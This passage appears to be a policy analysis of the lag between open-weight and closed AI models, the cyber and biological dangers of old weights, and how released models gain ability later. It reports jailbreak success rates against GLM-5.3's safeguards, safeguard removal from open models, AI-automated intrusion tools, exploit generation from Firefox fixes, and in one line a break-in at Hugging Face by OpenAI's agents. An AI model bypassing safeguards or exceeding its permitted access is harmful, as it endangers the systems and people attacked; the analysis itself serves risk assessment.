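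Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because the two hacking tests are public and still show wide gaps. The mathematics and science tests are now too easy. When every strong model scores above 90%, a follower appears to have caught up whether or not it has. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era, so measuring the whole history with one fixed set is a mistake.

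They also think nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two open models from the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Yet in the LessWrong figures, the lag was shortest when R1 came out. An open model can apparently be close to the best closed one on benchmarks even if few people want to use it.

### Hacking skills

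Researchers have studied cyber capabilities most closely, because defenders want to know how long they have before attackers can download a model that matches today's closed ones. In July 2026, AISI compared open and closed models using two kinds of test.

The narrower kind consists of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suit an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Both had been released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

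The other kind is a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. The one AISI describes most fully, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when released.

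A long task may show a wider gap because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes all 32 steps 52% of the time, while a model at 95% a step completes them 19% of the time. A short test would barely separate the two. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders.

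The two kinds of test together give a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal figure for open models released between January and September 2025 was 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

The open models were also much cheaper than the closed ones they matched. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the cost per task was $15.17 with Opus 4.6 versus $6.12 with GLM-5.2, and $12.50 with Opus 4.5 versus $0.28 with V4-Pro.

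Other cyber studies found similar lags. CAISI, like AISI, found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, which makes the lag a little over four months. An earlier study graded tasks by how long they take human professionals, ten of whom helped calibrate the times for 291 tasks. It placed GLM-5, the previous model, 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4-ai, which relays a summary from Jack Clark's newsletter.

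Epoch's separate index for cyber skills gives a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The longer figure may reflect a different way of counting rather than a gap that had widened since July. AISI counted from one model's release to another's, whereas Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests counting back from October. Counted from mid-August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the lag would be four to five months, well within AISI's range.

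It is less clear whether open models are catching up overall. The lag AISI measured in cyber skills shrank, the lag reported on LessWrong grew, and Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four between two studies that used different procedures. The lag also varies by skill. On a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind.

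### The jump of April 2026

Nearly all these figures measure how old the closed models are that today's best open model equals. Somebody deciding when to release a particular model's weights instead needs to know how long it will be until an open model equals that one.

Both questions have the same answer for a gap that has already closed, but the answers may differ for gaps that are still open, because a backward-looking study leaves those out until an open model closes them. By early 2024, GPT-4 had gone most of a year without an open model matching it on Epoch's index, and nobody could have known that the lag would end at 14 months. A custodian who relied on the usual lag would have released GPT-4's weights while the model was still clearly ahead.

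According to AISI, the arrival of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. AISI warns that its figure of 4 to 7 months for the lag between closed and open models is based on earlier closed models and does not predict whether open models will make the same jump.

Downloadable models had not caught up in June. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored far below both models on hacking and on the unpublished software test. Its ExploitBench score was little more than a third of Mythos Preview's.

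By August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had overtaken newer closed models at finding known security flaws but not at exploiting them, if Z.ai's own tests are a fair guide. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds such flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that this beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than the April models. GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench, where the model has to turn a flaw into a working attack.

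Six to seven months before Epoch published its result on 16 October is mid-March to mid-April, at the edge of the jump. If Epoch dated the match as it does in the general index, by the last day on which no closed model was clearly better, GLM-5.3 had probably caught up only with the models released just before the jump.

The results are different for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Those lags correspond to 1 September for Kimi and 9 June for Ergo, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, and both dates are well after April.

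So open models have very likely passed GPT-5.5 on general scores within eight months of its release. The evidence for Mythos Preview is weaker, because this kind of comparison may include only models on general sale. No independent test yet shows an open model matching either one on the hardest cyber work. If that is still true in December, the lag for those skills is already longer than AISI's range and still growing.

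### Why followers catch up

The makers of open models train them with less computation than the leaders use. Epoch lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations for training Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. By those figures, Kimi used about an eleventh of GPT-5's computation, and it came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5's release.

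Better algorithms explain part of this elevenfold difference. Scher's best guess is that latecomers need 20 times less training each year, which would cut the requirement about fourfold over 173 days. His higher figure of 60 times would cut it about sevenfold. The rest could come from an error in the guess about GPT-5, tuning to the benchmarks, Kimi's slightly lower score, or help that followers get from the leaders.

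One form of help is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it further trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on text written by R1 and published the result. A company can do the same with a rival's model by paying for access and saving the answers. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of an open model's ability came this way, because the developer does not have to disclose what text it used.

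Developers who are behind also learn from the leaders which methods work. OpenAI showed with o1-preview that training a model to reason at length improves its results, and DeepSeek had an open equivalent 4.3 months later. Open developers can learn from each other even more easily, since they can download each other's models and build on them.

Some recent gains came from post-training, which is further training of a finished model, without a new base model. Z.ai said when announcing its August release that "scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai got from one to the other in about two months. According to noze, DeepSeek V4 Flash followed the same pattern.

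Skilled people and willing investors matter too. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about a hundredth of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a quarter. But its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, and it plans a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money.

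None of this settles why the lag is a few months rather than a few years. Even close observers are surprised that it has stayed so short. *GLM-5.3*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, asks "how do they keep doing this" and admits to a kind of denial about the Chinese companies' progress.

### What could lengthen the lag

Computing power is the most obvious constraint. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months. If the shares stay the same, the absolute gap doubles too. The gap has not stopped the followers so far, but it could if the next improvements depend on very large training runs that no shortcut can replace.

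Leading developers can also slow their rivals by restricting access to their models. Distillation requires the stronger model's answers, which most rivals cannot get from a restricted model such as Mythos 5, so they have to reproduce its abilities without them. Such restrictions would make the measured lag longer and less reliable. Epoch already warns that its estimate may be too short because closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

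Open developers may also delay or withhold their weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it gave access only to chosen security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios. Epoch counted it as an open-weight model by October. A delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights adds directly to the lag, because other people have no substitute until they can download it. If the developer never published the weights, the lag would continue indefinitely.

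That last risk is concentrated in a few companies. The LessWrong study's results since July 2024 were basically the same when only Chinese open models were included, so Chinese developers have led among open models for two years. In Raschka's figures, the American model Ergo is almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. For a government that will not use Chinese models, or that loses access to them because Beijing or the companies change policy, the lag on general ability would currently be closer to six months than three.

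## Which dangers remain after the frontier has moved on?

A model that has lost its lead can still do everything it could do when its developer finished it. Sella Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at the US research organisation RAND, made this the main objection to relying on a model's age. His team had interviewed about 30 security experts about who might steal AI models and how. In a long interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Rodriguez asked him whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models arrives.

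Nevo said that how much a stolen model's age matters depends on what the thief wants. If states are competing to have the most capable models, he accepted that newer models make older ones less valuable, although he thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. He worried more about abuse. If tests showed that someone could use a model "to do something terrible", he would not care that its developer had a better one a few months later, because the old one could still be used for the same purpose.

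Nevo's August 2024 estimate of years is out of date, because open models now usually catch up within months. His point about abuse does not depend on the lag.

It also makes leaks more serious. Nevo asks listeners to imagine 50 employees who can read the weights, each with a 98% chance of not leaking them. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. He had an AI company in mind, but a government that received decrypted weights would also need staff to run them. A leak after two years would do the supplier little harm if the lead were the only thing worth protecting, but the recipient has to guard a dangerous model for as long as the danger lasts.

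### Absolute capability

A model's absolute capability is what it can do regardless of how good other models are. It does not fall when a better model comes out, and people with the weights can sometimes raise it by further training.

The harm that someone can do with a fixed capability changes as the rest of the world does. For example, a model that can exploit a software flaw is no threat to a computer whose owner has fixed that flaw. So old weights become less dangerous only as fast as defences improve, which may be much slower than the pace at which developers release new models.

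| Use of the old weights | What reduces the harm | Does a newer model elsewhere help? |
|---|---|---|
| Beating a rival state or company | The rival gets a better model | Yes, directly |
| Breaking into computers | Owners repair the flaws | Only if owners use it and install the repairs |
| Help with a biological weapon | Detection, vaccines, control of materials | Slowly, if at all |
| Making sexual images of children | Policing, removal of the images | Hardly |
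| Mass surveillance | Law and political resistance | Hardly |

Only the first of these uses fits the argument that old weights are safe to share because they have lost their value. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. Releasing a better image generator does nothing to reduce that harm. The paper also reports that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

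### Attacks with cheap, downloadable models

Cyberattacks provide the most evidence, and much of it is from the past few months. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers had adopted software, built by security testers to check defences, that lets an AI model carry out much of an intrusion by itself. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency thought the falling cost of attacks was largely due to this software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited, and said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

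The FBI had published an alert five days earlier about one such tool, Artex, which criminals had been using since at least August. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim, and one campaign stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the alert, reports that the developer took the software down in October. Copies, altered versions and a commercial edition kept spreading, and in early November researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. Artex is ordinary software, not model weights, but what happened after its developer tried to withdraw it is a fair guide to what a supplier could expect after a leak.

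On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had also responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

When a software maker publishes the code of a security fix before users receive the update, an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave this task to GLM-5.3, using only information available at the time. The model produced working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web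 page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. The research cost more than $100,000 in total, much of it spent building a realistic test environment. A similar amount spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no working attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch's team reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same attacks should now be harder.

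### How old were the models?

None of these cases involves a model as old as one a cautious custodian would choose to release. The FBI's December warning concerns AI-enabled attacks in general. The NCSC's explanation is about price and availability, and the attackers who bought resold access may have been using the newest closed models. The agency dates the rise to September, just after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, but criminals had started using Artex by August, so the timing does not show whether GLM-5.3 or Artex mattered more.

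GLM-5.3 was only one to two and a half months old when Mozilla released the versions that Epoch attacked. The result is still relevant to older closed models, because Epoch rates GLM-5.3's cyber skills as equal to those of the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that rating holds for this task, a closed model decrypted half a year after its launch could have attacked browsers that people were using that week.

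Anthropic has more direct evidence that a model did not have to be the best available to build attacks from software fixes. Its restricted model, Mythos Preview, built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Its weaker public models could also build some when its researchers turned the safeguards off.

The NCSC's finding that attackers are using familiar weaknesses also suggests that older models will remain dangerous. If cheap models succeed against systems whose owners have neglected basic precautions, they will stay useful to criminals until the owners improve their security, even after newer models are released. This is an inference, since the age of most models used in these attacks is unknown, but it is hard to believe that only the newest models can find a forgotten password.

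Safeguards can also matter more than a lead in capability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against the protected Claude models they tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this result. Epoch's team met no refusals from Z.ai or any other company hosting the model, although the team described its work as a security exercise. A criminal may get more help from a weaker model that never refuses than from a stronger one that does, and anyone with decrypted weights can remove the refusals.

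### Biology

A software maker can send a fix to millions of machines within days. Biological defences take far longer because defenders have to develop a vaccine or treatment, test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was a record. Defenders also can't prepare a vaccine for every agent an attacker might choose, whereas a software maker can at least search its own code for flaws.

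SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks and refused none of them. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", which is close to Nevo's point.

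A high score on such tasks does not prove that a model would enable an untrained person to make a weapon. That also takes materials and equipment, which a text model does not supply, and practical skill. These obstacles allow some protection that does not depend on AI developers. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA can follow up suspicious orders, and Nevo has co-written work on how they should do so.

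A model's age is least reassuring when the danger is biological. A lag of a few months behind the frontier is shorter than the fastest vaccine programme in history, and one successful attack could spread far beyond its first victims. If a supplier believed its model gave serious help with a biological weapon, it would have no good reason to think the model safe to release after two years, unless checks on materials had improved or the same help was already freely available.

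### Does the delay give defenders time to prepare?

Supporters of releasing older weights can reply that the delay gives defenders preparation time, the period in which they know about a dangerous capability and can use it themselves before attackers can get it freely. This period ends when the released weights reach attackers or an open model matches them, whichever happens first. Suppose an open model catches up after seven months. If the custodians wait two years to decrypt the weights, defenders get the full seven months. If the custodians decrypt after three months and the weights leak at once, defenders lose four of those months.

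Defenders achieved a lot in the time they had to prepare in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made comparable abilities available to everyone about five months later. Mozilla, which had early access, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

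The work can also be cheap. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of using frontier models on its own systems, puts the cost of the model's text at £13,000 for a month's work across nine organisations, or about £1,400 each. It reports that the organisations repaired every critical weakness they found, and that there was no sign anyone had exploited them.

But a security fix protects a machine only once its owner installs it. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, a personal blog post, makes a strong case for using the time left before cheap hacking models spread, but calls deployment the hard part. The volume of fixes makes deployment harder. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities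 in its core in one month. An organisation with old or specialised equipment may be unable to install such fixes without stopping work.

Attackers can also learn where to look from every published fix, as Epoch's experiment showed. If 99% of Firefox's roughly 200 million users installed an update promptly, about 2 million would still be exposed to a flaw that was now public. Old weights may therefore become more useful to an attacker for a while, since the model's skills stay the same as more fixes are published. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that agents may be able to exploit partly repaired systems faster and more cheaply than standard tests suggest, because one model can build on another's progress.

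This reply works only if the repairs reach the vulnerable machines before the period ends and the countries at risk have access to the advanced model during that period. The European Union lost its offer of Mythos in June, so European defenders had to rely mostly on fixes that others produced. Giving them old weights later would not make up for the time they lost.

Developers of open models may delay release only briefly. Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Axios reported that the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. That may be enough time to warn a few software makers, but most hospitals could not replace a vulnerable system in two weeks.

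### Defenders with better models

A related reply is that defenders get better models too. By the time custodians release a model, its supplier and the supplier's customers have a stronger one, which they can use to find the flaws the old model would find and to watch for attacks. On this view, how capable the old weights are matters less than how attackers' capabilities compare with defenders'.

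This could well be true of a large company with good engineers, but it would also have to be true of the weakest important targets, because attackers can choose among them. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expected attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep pace (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A defender's agent could switch off a hospital's records by making a mistake in a live system, while an attacker loses nothing if an agent's attempt fails.

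At the time of Chismon's warning, software makers had been publishing fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported one. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the long run, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about it.

A defender who rents a stronger model can lose access to it, as foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 in June, while an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them. A country that wants insurance against such a cutoff therefore cannot assume that its defenders will always have the better model.

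Old weights can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

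Unrepaired systems weaken this reply for the same reason they weaken the argument from preparation time. A better model can help owners learn of a flaw sooner, but the flaw remains on machines they have forgotten, cannot afford to replace or are not allowed to switch off. The old model works as well against those machines as it did when it was new.

### When an equal model is already free

The strongest reply is based on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what freely available models already allow, and it does not depend on defences. If anyone can download an equally capable model, decrypting the older closed one gives criminals little they don't already have, however dangerous both models are. The old model can therefore still be dangerous, as Nevo's objection shows, without its release making things worse.

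The security publication Lawfare describes how quickly an open model can catch up with closed ones. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026, about two months after Opus 4.5 and about six weeks after GPT-5.2. An independent evaluation found Kimi competitive with them on structured hacking tasks, though not as good at discovering and exploiting new flaws. By February, withholding the weights of the older closed models would therefore have prevented very little on the structured tasks, though it might still have prevented some discovery and exploitation of new flaws.

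So the two models have to be equal at the dangerous task, not just similar in overall score. A custodian who compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview on CAISI's science questions alone would have judged them nearly equal and released far more hacking ability than was already public.

Even models with equal scores on the right test can solve different tasks. Suppose a closed and an open model each solve 60 of 100 dangerous tasks, but only 45 of these are the same. Someone with both models can solve 75, so releasing the closed one adds 15 tasks. Assessors of marginal risk therefore have to check which tasks each model solves and whether people can use the models together.

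The free model must also be about as easy to obtain, run and modify as the closed model would be after release. If it is much more expensive to run, harder to strip of its safeguards or available only to a few partners, releasing the closed model could still add danger. Once people have downloaded the open weights, though, the comparison is unlikely to change, because nobody can withdraw those weights either.

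If many suppliers reason this way, the total danger keeps growing, even though each can truthfully say that its release adds little to the last one. Custodians could avoid contributing to this by releasing a model only after an equal open model existed, since they would never be the first to publish a capability. But the recipient would get a model whose dangerous skills, at least, it could already have downloaded.

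### Taking the knowledge out before release

A supplier might instead release a model that has never learned the dangerous material. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, its open-weight model of October 2026, by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company announced the reduction in hacking ability together with the model, while planning to publish the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

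The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model still gained 48 points over the old one, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained otherwise, so Moonshot removed about a sixth of the improvement. Before the weights came out, Ament and colleagues thought early results showed that K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work used to break into Firefox.

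This is probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill. A model that can read a large program, work out why it fails and write code to test the explanation has most of what it needs to find a security flaw. Developers can remove texts about attacks from the training data, but not the programming skill if they want to sell the model to programmers. Casper and colleagues list as an open question how well removing data can limit a harmful skill that is closely tied to a useful one, and they give offensive and defensive hacking as an example.

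They are more hopeful about biology. Several teams have greatly reduced what models know about dangerous biology by filtering the training data, and the results seem to last best when the filter covers a whole field of science. One method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents, so a health ministry that received such a model might find it weak in the biology the ministry wanted. Another attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, was ineffective. Developers often publish too little about their filtering for outsiders to tell why one attempt worked and another did not.

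Filtering is applied to the data before training, and Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. A frontier model locked in joint custody therefore contains whatever its developer let it learn, possibly years before anyone decides to unlock it. The supplier could train a second, filtered version for the custodians, but it would have to pay for another large training run and decide in advance which fields to leave out. Recipients would then hold a different model from the one they had been renting, and would need to test before an emergency whether it could do their work.

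Moonshot's choice also affects the marginal risk of releasing a closed model's weights. If the best open models have had some of their hacking skill removed, a closed model with the same general ability may be better at hacking than anything the public can download. As open developers become more careful, a supplier would have to wait longer before it could release an unfiltered model without adding to the danger.

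## Can released weights become more capable later?

People keep finding better ways to use and retrain released models, so a model may become more capable after its release even though the numbers in the original file stay the same. It may have latent capabilities, which nobody can draw out when the weights are released but which later techniques reveal. The argument for releasing older weights depends on the recipient's model not improving in this way while developers elsewhere build better ones.

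Nesov (2024) described the problem in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, a LessWrong post published two days after OpenAI released o1-preview. Open-weight models of the time, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, did not seem capable of anything dangerous. But o1 showed that further training could make a model of about GPT-4's level reason usefully at length. Nesov worried that a developer would release a larger model's weights before outsiders knew how to do this training. Testers would then judge the model harmless because they could not add the training themselves, and a few months later anyone might be able to add it.

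A 2025 LessWrong comment gave the example of Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta released in July 2024. By February 2025, the commenter wrote, anyone could turn it into a reasoning model very cheaply by training it on about 1,000 worked examples. The commenter concluded that a model's present abilities are the wrong measure of what has spread, because later discoveries change them. Better measures would be the computation used in training and how well the model predicts text, which are fixed when the weights are released.

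### What 1,000 examples can do

The figure of 1,000 comes from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba about a thirteenth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They collected 59,029 questions, many of them in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then picked 1,000 of these for quality, difficulty and variety. Training the model on these took 26 minutes on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. That would cost $21 to $35 at $3 to $5 per chip-hour.

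They also changed how the model ran. When it produced the signal to stop reasoning, their software blocked the signal and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to find and correct a mistake. The last column of the table shows the scores of a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen before | After 1,000 examples | With "Wait" added | DeepSeek's version, 800,000 examples |
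|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 26.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 72.6 |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 84.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 49.0 | 56.6 | 59.6 | 62.1 |

So 1,000 examples and a software trick produced about two-thirds of DeepSeek's gain on the competition problems and four-fifths on the science questions. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 56.7% means 17 correct answers instead of 8.

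Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model's original training already included a great deal of reasoning, and that their examples "just activate" the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reuses the experiment, is more definite and says the result reveals that reasoning is latent in the weights. In support of this view, only 54% of the answers in the 1,000 examples were correct, so the model probably learned a way of working more than mathematics. But the choice of examples mattered a lot. With 1,000 examples picked at random from the same pool, the AIME score reached only 36.7, which would be surprising if any set of examples could activate the ability.

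Someone deciding whether to release weights has little reason to care whether the ability was hidden or easy to teach. A bigger problem is that s1 did not test the commenter's example, Llama 3.1 405B. It retrained Qwen2.5, which was only about four months old.

### Two attempts on Llama itself

Two companies did retrain it, with far more than 1,000 examples. NVIDIA describes its version, LN-Ultra, in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). The company first cut the model from 405 billion weights to 253 billion to make it run faster, then trained it on 153 billion tokens of text to repair the damage and improve it. It then used a collection of 33 million examples, about 3.9 million of which contained written-out reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted hard questions many times and was rewarded for correct answers. That stage alone took about 140,000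 hours of H100 chip time.

Nous Research, a smaller American developer, kept the model at full size. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on about 5 million examples, 3.5 million of which included reasoning. The training used 71,616 hours of computing time on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. The table compares both versions with the original and with their main open rivals, the two editions of R1.

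| Test (% correct) | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | R1, January 2025 | LN-Ultra, April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 | Hermes 4 405B, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 81.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 78.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 |

NVIDIA produced the figures for the original Llama, R1 and LN-Ultra, and Nous produced the other two columns with somewhat different settings. NVIDIA also chose which version of its model to publish partly by its benchmark scores, so LN-Ultra's scores are probably slightly inflated. Neither the different settings nor this selection could explain gains this large. The original Llama solved none of the 2025 competition problems, and nine months later a descendant solved nearly three-quarters of them.

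Most of the gain came from imitation. On GPQA, learning from examples raised the score of NVIDIA's model from 43.4 to 66.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 76.0. NVIDIA found that imitation could bring the model close to R1, but that it needed reinforcement learning to surpass R1. NVIDIA also disputes the idea that small sets of examples are enough for programming. In its experiments, coding scores kept rising as the number of examples grew from 25,000 to 736,000, with no sign of levelling off.

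At $3 to $5 per chip-hour, NVIDIA's reinforcement learning would cost $420,000 to $700,000 and Nous's training $215,000 to $360,000, excluding staff, failed runs and the writing of the examples. These sums are small next to the cost of the original model. Zvi's *Llama Llama-3-405B?* puts the computation used to train Llama at 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. If every H100 had managed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly its limit for this kind of training, NVIDIA's reinforcement learning would have used 5 × 10²³, or 1.3% of that. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, R1's reinforcement learning cost an estimated $1 million, when leading companies often spent tens of millions on a model's original training.

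The commenter was therefore right that later training could make Llama much more capable for a tiny fraction of its original cost, but the known successes cost thousands of times more than s1 did. A government or a well-funded criminal group could easily pay that. Others could then get the improved weights for free, because NVIDIA and Nous both published them.

Improving released weights may also take fewer experts in future. PostTrainBench tests how well AI systems can improve an open-weight model on their own. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports that Locus, a system from the startup Intology, scored 44.7%, higher than every frontier AI agent it was compared with. Locus also beat the human baseline when it used a huge amount of computing.

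### Other ways to get more from old weights

Some techniques leave the weights alone. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed 14 ways of improving a finished model, with and without further training. To compare them, they asked how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computation *C* does as well after the improvement as an unimproved model trained with *C*′, then

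compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

Most of the measurable techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

One way to make released weights more capable is to spend more computation on each answer. In one example, a small programming model made a million attempts at each problem and submitted the most promising few. It beat a model that was trained with 100 times more computation but made only a thousand attempts. But this has limits. In s1, the benefit of adding "Wait" to make the model reason for longer levelled off after about six additions.

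Thinking for longer also does little for a model that doesn't know the relevant facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) varied the thinking time of 14 reasoning models and found that longer thinking was not yet an effective way to improve their performance on tasks that rely heavily on factual knowledge. Switching on reasoning in Hermes 4 raised its score on the AIME 2024 math exam from 11.4 to 81.9, but its score on short factual questions rose only from 22.1 to 25.8.

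Better software around a model can make up for some of its weaknesses. A program can let the model search the web, run code, keep notes and try again after a failure. Davidson and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, inside a program that explored many possible solutions, beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a coding test. GPT-4 had taken about ten times more computation to train, but the program made GPT-3.5 about 80 times more expensive to run. They also describe a system in which researchers connected copies of GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and it planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemicals. Anyone can write such a program years after a model's release and use it with the old weights.

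The last method, learning from a stronger model's outputs, suits old weights especially well. Davidson and colleagues put its gain at about 10 in the case they studied, but note that it can't improve the largest models because they have no better model to learn from. An old model always has one, and even stronger models become available as it ages. For example, NVIDIA could not have copied R1's reasoning in July 2024 because R1 did not exist yet.

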